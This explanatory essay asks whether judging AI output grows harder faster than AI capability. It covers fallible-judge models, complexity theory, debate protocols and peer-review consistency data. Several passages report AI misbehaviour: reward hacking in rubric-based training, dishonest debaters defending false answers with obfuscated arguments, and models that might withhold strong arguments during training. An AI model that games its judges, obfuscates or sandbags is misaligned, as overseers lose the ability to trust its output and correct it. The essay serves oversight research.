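# Does judging excellence get harder faster than AI capability grows, and what follows for scalable oversight?

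## What it means for judging to get harder faster than capability grows

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers use judgments of a model's output to train it and to decide how far to trust it. A person or another model decides whether an answer, a program or a medical opinion is right, or which of two versions is better. In the early years of language models, the judges could usually do the work better than the models could. On a growing range of tasks they no longer can, and people now judge work close to, or beyond, the best that people do. If judgments lose reliability faster than models gain ability, training will reward output that only looks excellent, and models that ought to fail tests will pass them. Whether this is happening depends on what gets harder and what "faster" means.

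### Verdicts and judges

Judges' verdicts affect a model most directly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, each response earns a numerical reward, and highly rewarded responses become more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how these rewards are set. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended work, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights, some of them negative to penalise faults. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the summed weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. The paper ranks all actual judges below an "oracle" that always returns the truth, which nobody can build. Human and model judges only approximate it, and two of them may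 agree and both be wrong, so agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate.

Developers still use human judgments to improve the newest models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", or choosing between outputs. In its assessment of biological and chemical risks, the card lists a tendency to make mistakes that "require significant expertise to catch" among Mythos 5.1's weaknesses.

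A judge is whoever or whatever gives the verdict. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as further training on good examples, can make it perform well, even if it doesn't perform well when simply asked. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the judge and the system being judged. Excellence means quality near the top of what the best practitioners achieve, as measured by ground truth, meaning an answer known to be right for reasons that don't depend on the judge.

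The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, which fits judges who are competent but scarce. Bowman and colleagues later defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs, which fits judges who are less capable than the systems they supervise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses the term for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes weak evaluators that are not human. One proposed protocol is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Researchers test such methods by sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise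 a model with some form of help and experts then check how well they did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

### A model of a fallible judge

Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* offers a useful way to frame the problem. It set out how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens. Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. In his model, each specimen has a typical perceived excellence, and how excellent it seems on any one occasion varies around that level.

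In the simplest version the scatter has the same standard deviation, s, for both specimens, and the two errors are independent. Let one output be better than the other by an amount D. The judge perceives a difference that averages D and has a standard deviation of s√2, because the errors of two readings combine. The judge ranks the pair correctly whenever the perceived difference comes out positive, so

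ranking accuracy = Φ(D / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 1, a difference of D = 1 gives an accuracy of 76%. A difference of D = 0.25 gives 57%, not much better than tossing a coin.

That is random error, which varies from judge to judge and shrinks when many verdicts are averaged. Averaging does not reduce systematic error. Suppose every judge favors some feature of the worse output, such as its length or confident tone, and this adds 0.5 to that output's apparent quality. The perceived difference now averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and accuracy falls from 57% to 43%. Adding judges lowers accuracy further, to about 24% for the majority of 25 judges and about 8% for the majority of 101.

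Thurstone partly recognized this difficulty. He thought it safe to assume a normal spread of opinion in a group unless the group was split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimen. A prejudice that the whole group shares is harder to detect than one that splits it, because the group's judgments look orderly.

The model also asks for an assumption that he did not make. In Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*|

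Thurstone's "A Law of Comparative Judgment" states that the proportions in its law are not proportions of "correct" judgements, because there is no standard outside the judges' choices for which choice is correct. Talking about ranking accuracy requires the further assumptions that true quality exists and that something other than the judge can establish it. These assumptions are easy to grant for a mathematical proof but arguable for a legal memorandum.

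### Three reasons why judging gets harder

In this model, ranking accuracy can fall because the candidates are closer in quality, random error grows, or systematic error grows. The table shows some cases. The column for 16 judges assumes that they average their scores and that their random errors are independent. The last column is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the quality lost when it happens.

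| Situation | D | s | Systematic error | Accuracy, one judge | Accuracy, 16 judges | Average quality lost, one judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% | 99.8% | 0.24 |
| Closer candidates | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 57% | 76% | 0.11 |
| More random error | 1 | 4 | 0 | 57% | 76% | 0.43 |
| Systematic error, close candidates | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 24% | 0.14 |
| Systematic error, distant candidates | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 43% | 24% | 0.57 |

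Judging gets harder in the mildest way when the candidates become closer in quality. The judge picks the worse one more often, but it is so little worse that the average loss falls. Someone who only wants a good answer can ignore the problem, but it matters to a developer who wants to keep improving a model, because training advances by small steps. The number of judges needed to detect a step is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a step a quarter as large takes 16 times as many judges.

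When random error grows, the developer needs just as many extra judges as when candidates get closer, and until it pays for them, each mistake does four times as much harm. Accuracy alone does not show whether the candidates have become closer or the random error has grown, because the formula uses only the ratio of D to s. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in rising order of excellence. The scatter of perceptions grows by 50% from each specimen to the next. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the step in excellence from B to C is 50% larger than the step from A to B.

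When a systematic error outweighs the true difference in quality, adding more judges won't make the verdict correct. Training can also enlarge the error by producing more of whatever the judges overrate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a pattern like this. The rubrics it analyses mostly reward responses for containing something and give little reward for avoiding faults. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the lopsided rubrics caused the errors.

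A judge's error rate is therefore not enough to predict how much harm its errors will do in training. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues on hard medical questions, two judge models agreed with the reference judges about equally well, each scoring roughly 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge gave some of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left the trained model worse than before training. The experiments do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the trained model can exploit errors that lean in a consistent direction but not scattered ones.

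### What "faster" could mean

"Faster" compares two rates, but capability has no agreed unit in which to state one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this. Benchmark scores put models in a rough order, but ten more points may not always mean the same gain in ability. Ratings such as Elo measure only the odds of winning. The research organisation METR uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. On that measure Claude Opus 4.5 stood at 293 minutes and its successor Opus 4.6 at 719. The size of that gain depends on whether it is counted in minutes or doublings. The update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined, but only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight in the climb from one minute to 293.

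The difficulty of judging also has no single natural scale. A fall in accuracy from 76% to 57% can be described as a loss of 19 percentage points or as a sixteenfold rise in the number of judges needed. Either difficulty or capability can therefore appear to grow faster, depending on the scales chosen. According to the essay, levels can still be ranked even though the distances between them depend on the scale, so experiments can settle some versions of the question.

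One version of the claim holds the judges fixed. The same people, with the same tools and time, rank pairs of outputs from successively stronger models, and an experimenter checks their rankings against ground truth. If accuracy falls from one generation of models to the next, judging has become harder for those people, however capability is measured. The experimenter should report how far apart the outputs were in quality, since a smaller gap can also lower accuracy. The alignment researcher Jan Leike uses this version in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says that AI takes on harder and harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate does not scale with AI progress. He expects training on human preferences to start failing around the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

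Fixed judges are a slightly artificial case, because real judges can use AI too. In a second version, judges get the best help available at the time, and the question is whether their accuracy holds steady from one generation of AI to the next. If it does, help is keeping pace. This is the hope behind amplified oversight, which is *Human-AI Complementarity*'s term for using AI to extend people's ability to evaluate AI. In terms of the model, though, help can reduce random error while adding a systematic error that the assistant shares with the system being judged. Help may also be weakest where people need it most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that an AI judge's accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on queries where the model needed a user's feedback to repair a spoiled answer than on queries where it could repair the answer unaided.

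The remaining version of the question is whether judging is getting more expensive relative to producing. Both can be measured in hours or money, so the problem of units disappears. Suppose a report takes 40 hours to write and four to check. If AI cuts the writing to one hour and the checking still takes four, checking goes from taking a tenth as long as writing to taking four times as long, even though no judge has become less accurate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this asymmetry. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the task depends on an expert's wage and experience and on how long the truth takes to come out, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The paper defines the "measurability gap" as the share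 of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably verify.

They conclude that the gap will widen. This follows largely from how they wrote the two formulas, in which computing power lowers the cost of automating but does not appear in the cost of verifying. One would want to measure whether AI also makes verification cheap. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots, so cheaper checking helps little unless it stays accurate.

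### Picking the best and rejecting the bad

So far the judge has ranked outputs, but often a judge must instead decide whether to reject a single output for falling below an acceptable standard. This takes only one reading, which introduces only one error, so the judge rejects an output a distance d below the standard with probability Φ(d/s). At s = 1, the judge rejects an output two units below the standard 98% of the time, but correctly ranks two fine outputs a quarter of a unit apart only 57% of the time. A judge can therefore reliably reject bad outputs even if it can't reliably pick the best one.

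Which job matters depends on what the judging is for. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training depends on telling "excellent" responses from "merely great ones". It starts from the standard result that training multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), where β is a constant and a smaller β means harder optimisation. Because the reward is in the exponent, mistakes about the highest-scoring responses matter far more than other mistakes. When optimisation is pushed to its limit, a judge who ranks the better half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the worse half still steers the model to the best response. A judge who ranks the worse half correctly but reverses the better half steers it to the median response, so the model gains nothing from training.

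Their experiments also support this. They refined rubrics by having a model compare pairs of answers and write down how they differed. On health questions, a model trained with rubrics refined on one pair of good answers beat a fixed rival 22.4% of the time. The figure was 26.5% with one pair of great answers and 34.4% with four diverse pairs of great answers. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests, which favours the method. But scores on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-curated rubrics, also rose, from 0.29 to 0.35.

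For safety, rejecting bad output is often the more important job, and the danger is output that is subtly wrong. If an answer is two units below the bar but looks two units better than it is, the chance of catching it drops from 98% to 50%, and adding judges with the same blind spot does not help. Length seems to make errors somewhat harder to catch. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well a model detects errors in AI-written medical answers and found that it caught errors less often in longer answers. The correlation was weak (−0.16), and length accounted for only about 35% to 43% of the differences in detection between the models that wrote the answers. The stronger models generally had fewer detectable errors, and the study leaves open how much of the remaining gap comes from something other than length.

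## Is checking work easier than doing it? Arguments from theory

Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on the idea that people can check work they could not do themselves. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of this idea, which both optimists and sceptics appeal to.

### Certificates

Someone who wants to know whether 8,633 has any factors other than 1 and itself could try the prime numbers in order, failing 23 times before reaching 89, which divides it. Someone given the pair 89 and 97 only has to multiply them. The pair is a certificate, a short piece of extra information that makes a "yes" easy to check. The gap between finding factors and checking them grows with longer numbers. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method recovers them from their product in a practical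 amount of time on existing machines.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has such a certificate. The certificate's length and the time to check it may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. When the answer is "no", nothing may pass the check. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P.

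Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026, although AI had settled several neighbouring problems that autumn. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain NP problems take exponential time, and raised it to 96% when the two companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

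Whether P = NP has limited bearing on oversight. Basu and Sabin point out that a proof that P = NP might not yield a method fast enough to use. A proof that P ≠ NP would establish only that some problems are harder to solve than to check. Neither proof would show whether a research plan comes with a certificate that can be checked quickly. If the checker is as able as the doer, checking can never be much harder than doing, because the checker can always redo the work. But a person judging a stronger AI system is less able than the system, so this argument does not apply.

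### The case for optimism

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example is that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large code base, but can quickly confirm a bug if a second model names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. He adds that spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and that buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. He grants that cryptography has exceptions and doubts that anyone has a good way to recognise good economic policy. But he thinks the principle holds for alignment research, the work he most wants AI to take over.

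Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, argues that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. It is far easier for physicists to see that general relativity explains the known phenomena than it would have been to invent the theory. A good GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, is very hard to build, but anybody who can run programs on it can easily test it. Christiano extends the claim to philosophy, futurism and alignment ideas, where he admits the evidence is less objective.

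Several of these examples come with conditions. Christiano says judging a machine learning paper may require independent replications or the code, which is more than the paper usually contains. Judging software is easy if the judge can use it and the programmer supplies clear explanations and good tests. A replication or a working chip is evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion, much like the factors 89 and 97. For philosophy and alignment ideas, his condition is a convincing justification. This is a weaker safeguard, because rewarding a model for judges' approval gives it practice at sounding convincing.

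### Sending back what one cannot check

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes that checking work is generally easier than doing it. One of his arguments is that knowing what to look for takes expertise. A person who can't program may see that a piece of code works, but won't think to ask how easily others could understand it or modify it later. Wentworth expects judging to be not much easier than doing when most of the difficulty lies in knowing what to look for.

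Wentworth's other argument uses the halting problem, where checking is harder than producing an example. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. Wentworth attributes the difficulty to requiring the checker to handle every input, a requirement that matters most when an adversary chooses the input.

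Christiano replies that a judge need not be able to evaluate every input. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Checking whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't clearly halt. This puts the burden of proof on the producer, as the definition of NP does.

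The reply covers work that the judge knows is unclear, but not work that looks clear and is wrong. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) and had no reason to send it back, because nobody had found the flaw.

Asking again can even concentrate errors of this kind. Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts are clearly sound, 5% have a flaw that the judge can't see, and the other 75% look wrong or unclear. A judge who sends drafts back until one passes will accept a flawed one 20% of the time, four times the rate among the drafts. On a harder task, clearly sound drafts might fall to 2% while hidden flaws stay at 5%, and the judge would then accept a flawed draft 71% of the time. Refusing drafts works only while hidden flaws are rare compared with clearly sound work, and harder tasks could easily make that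 ratio worse.

Christiano answered that someone else can point out what the judge missed. Finding a security hole in software is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, and AI systems can find the holes. He asked for examples of flaws that people can't confirm even after someone shows them. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He also cited the unreliability of juries, but this is weak evidence because juries can go wrong for reasons unrelated to whether they can follow an argument.

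Even if Christiano is right about reported flaws, the judge still has to decide how likely a flaw is when the critic reports none. Suppose 30% of submissions contain a hidden flaw. If the critic finds such flaws 90% of the time, a submission with no reported flaw has about a 4% chance of containing one. If the critic finds them only 10% of the time, the chance is still 28%. The judge therefore needs to know how often the critic finds flaws, which is hard to measure on work beyond the judge's own ability. The theory of debate tries to establish when a judge can rely on a critic.

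### How debate extends a weak judge's reach

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and work out what it can decide with different kinds of help. Alone, the judge can answer questions in P. With one AI system supplying certificates, it can answer questions in NP. If a second system may then attack the first one's answer, the judge can also handle questions where a good answer has to survive every possible objection. Each further exchange extends the range. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the range reaches PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right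 verdict if both debaters play optimally.

One of their illustrations is a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a range. In the small version below, Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, but there are 18. In each round she must say how many lie in each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
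| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

The judge checks that Alice's two counts add up in every round and then tests whether 51 is prime. It is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must be false too, and Bob can follow the error into smaller ranges until only one number is left. Six rounds and one test replace 64 tests, and doubling the range adds only one round.

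*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. The paper considers debates in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step. The judge reads where Bob is pointing and then the three bits that show whether that step is right. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, that is 23 bits.

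Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true count for every range, which no real computer could work out for very large ranges. For real systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where it holds. They also worry that people may too readily accept arguments for what they already believe.

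### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with relying on debaters to find each other's errors. In debates they ran between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. They call these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, citing a standard test that shows it isn't prime and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. One of those two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that.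 Dividing the range further, as in the debate about primes, doesn't help if the honest debater never knows which half to dispute.

The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof has an error somewhere. So whichever debater is honest, the judge sees one who trusts a long argument and another who says that it contains an error but can't find it. Spot checks barely help, because if one of a thousand steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time.

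Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. But they could build less recognisable versions for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they give a recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, either the answer is true or the debater has collected enough plausible false premises to defend it.

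The problem hurts honest debaters too. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's confidence may come from long experience and concepts the layperson lacks. This probably applies to a lot of expert opinion about which of two good pieces of work is better.

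If the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust an argument only when it is short enough for the debaters to find any error, or so robust that a few errors wouldn't overturn it. The class of problems the judge can decide then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is much like NP except that the checker may use randomness. Christiano's answer to Wentworth also fails when the debaters can't find an error, because nobody can point out what the judge missed.

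### Protocols that allow for hidden flaws

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The human judge rules on a fixed number of points, however long the argument is. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, Alice estimates what share of human raters would find a clear methodological flaw. If she says 75% and Bob disagrees, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

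This requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, which rules out the expert's intuitive 90%. The debaters must be able to produce the argument and predict human judgements very accurately. The conclusion also can't be too sensitive to small changes in those judgements, because the number of rulings the judge must make grows with the square of that sensitivity.

The theorem also treats the raters' opinion as the truth. If most raters overlook the same flaw in a caffeine study, Alice wins by predicting that they will overlook it. The method can handle raters who disagree at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some set of questions, including when the errors are systematic.

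*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't require the full argument to be written out. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains points, and she gains more the larger his error. People rule only on the last question. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't identify a probability that is badly wrong, so she gains very few points from an obfuscated argument.

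But Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If it has many steps that must all hold, a little doubt about each adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only with a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, the claim that a majority do has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10.

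The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, the claim about the drug needs about 64 debates and the chain needs about 1,000, which is no better than picking steps to check at random. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

When these conditions fail, honest arguments may lose, but dishonest ones still don't win on average. This resembles Christiano's advice to send back whatever is unclear, except that nobody has to spot the particular flaw. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from a faulty definition of stability. For mathematics, where arguments tend to be long chains, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs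 instead.

A similar condition appears when there is no second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single AI system can prove its conclusion to a judge who checks only a few of the human judgements behind it, provided that errors in a small share of those judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. Their main method is spot-checking. If at least 1% of the judgements would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, 300 random checks will expose a wrong conclusion 95% of the time, however long the argument is. They have a second method for judgements or data with a simple algebraic structure. They also cite a proof that no such method works for all computations. When a conclusion depends on every judgement, the judge may have to check them all.

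None of these theorems shows that training will produce debaters who argue as well as they can. In 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out what else a safety argument based on debate would need. It would need evidence that models aren't withholding strong arguments during training to stop developers from reinforcing them, and the team doesn't yet know how to get robust evidence of this. It would also need human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough.

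### Correct is easier to certify than best

Most of these results are about checking whether a claim is true. Checking whether a piece of work is the best possible can be harder, even when quality has an exact measure. Suppose a delivery company asks whether any route through 50 towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres. A route of 1,990 kilometres is a certificate for "yes". But finding that route doesn't show that it is the shortest, because that is a claim about every other route as well.

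For some problems, a short certificate can prove that a solution is the best possible. If 100 litres a minute flow through a network of pipes, and all the water has to pass through a few pipes that can carry 100 litres a minute between them, then no other arrangement can carry more. Nobody knows a certificate for delivery routes that is always short, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists. They can't prove this, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

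Debate can substitute for the missing certificate. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob may propose somewhere else. If the judge can correctly rank any two options, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination, because otherwise Bob will name a better one. This is demanding, because Bob must be able to find a better alternative if one exists, and the judge must rank two good options correctly even when they are close in quality. The ranking may also depend on facts that come out late in the debate. For example, Bob proposes Bali, which looks better until Alice mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks.

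When an answer comes with a certificate, checking it need not get harder as AI improves. Multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,633 takes the same effort whoever found them. For answers without certificates, theory gives no rate at which judging gets harder, because that depends on how good the critics are and how stable the arguments are. Much professional work includes both kinds of answer. A reader of a legal memorandum can confirm that a citation is wrong by looking up the case, but no comparable check shows that the memorandum makes the strongest argument available, so people usually ask other experts to judge that.

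## How reliably experts rank the best human work

Researchers in several fields have tested how reliably experts rank human work by giving them the same work to judge twice. These tests can show whether experts disagree more about the best work than about ordinary work. If they do, some of the difficulty of judging advanced AI comes from the excellence of the work, and would remain even if the judge were as capable as the AI.

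### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

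Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment that they ran in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions. They chose 10% of the papers at random, assigned each twice the usual number of reviewers, and randomly split those reviewers into two committees without telling them about the experiment. The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers analysed. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

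Two lotteries that accepted the same share of papers would have given different decisions on 35.1% of them, so real reviewing removed about 35% of that disagreement. That proportion is essentially Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

Reviewing does not seem to have become noisier as the field has grown. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 range from 20% to 25% with no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. The steady rate is also weak evidence about whether judging gets harder as capability grows, because the reviewers came from the same field as the authors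 and presumably improved along with them.

The 2021 committees agreed much less about the very best papers than about which papers to accept. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Agreement beyond chance was 8% for these selections, compared with 35% for acceptance.

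Relative to chance, committees at NeurIPS 2021 recognised good papers about as reliably as bad ones. A second committee would have rejected 51% of the papers the first accepted and accepted only 15% of those it rejected, but this difference comes from the acceptance rate. A lottery would have rejected 77% of the accepted papers and accepted 23% of the rejected ones, and the committees' figures were both 35% lower.

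How often grant reviewers agree on funding can also be a misleading measure of how close their scores are. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring applications. The reviewers' scores were further apart for the poorer applications, but they agreed more often about funding them because both scores usually fell on the same side of the funding line.

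### Restriction of range

Lower agreement at the top can also have a purely statistical cause. Suppose a judge scores eight papers and is wrong by two points every time.

| Paper | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge's score | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.75 across all eight papers but only 0.49 across the best four, E to H. The judge's errors are the same size in both cases, but the best four differ less in quality, so the errors hide more of the differences between them. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

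The effect can be large. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) cites a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

In the model of a fallible judge, this is the case where the candidates are closer in quality and the judge's random error is unchanged. Judges still rank the best work with low accuracy, but that does not show that they make larger errors when they assess excellent work.

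The NeurIPS results can be compared with what restriction of range would produce. Across all papers in the 2021 experiment, the two committees' average final scores correlated at 0.59. If scores follow a bell curve and the noise is the same at every level of quality, this correlation is enough to predict how often the committees should disagree at different cut-offs.

| Papers above the cut-off | Share of all papers | Turned down by the other committee | Prediction with constant noise | Prediction for a lottery |
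| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted papers and near misses | 34.4% | 43% | 40% | 66% |
| Accepted papers | 22.7% | 51% | 49% | 77% |
| Accepted papers, without borderline ones | 16.0% | 63% | 55% | 84% |
| Talks and spotlights | 3.1% | 89% | 75% | 97% |

Noise that is the same for papers of any quality accounts for almost all the disagreement about ordinary acceptance and much of the increase in disagreement towards the top. The remaining disagreement is weak evidence that judgments of the best papers are noisier. With constant noise, about seven papers should have appeared on both committees' lists of talks and spotlights, but there would still be about a 9% chance of three or fewer. The committees also chose talks partly for their broad interest, which may be more a matter of taste than quality is.

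Reviewers also have trouble ranking papers that are far below the best. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), Shah and colleagues found that about 45% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2015 and 30% in 2016 fell into a "messy middle" where reviewers agreed little more than they would by chance. Much of the difficulty comes from choosing between papers of similar quality, whether or not they are among the best.

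### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Agreement between committees does not show that either is right, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the citations the papers had received seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

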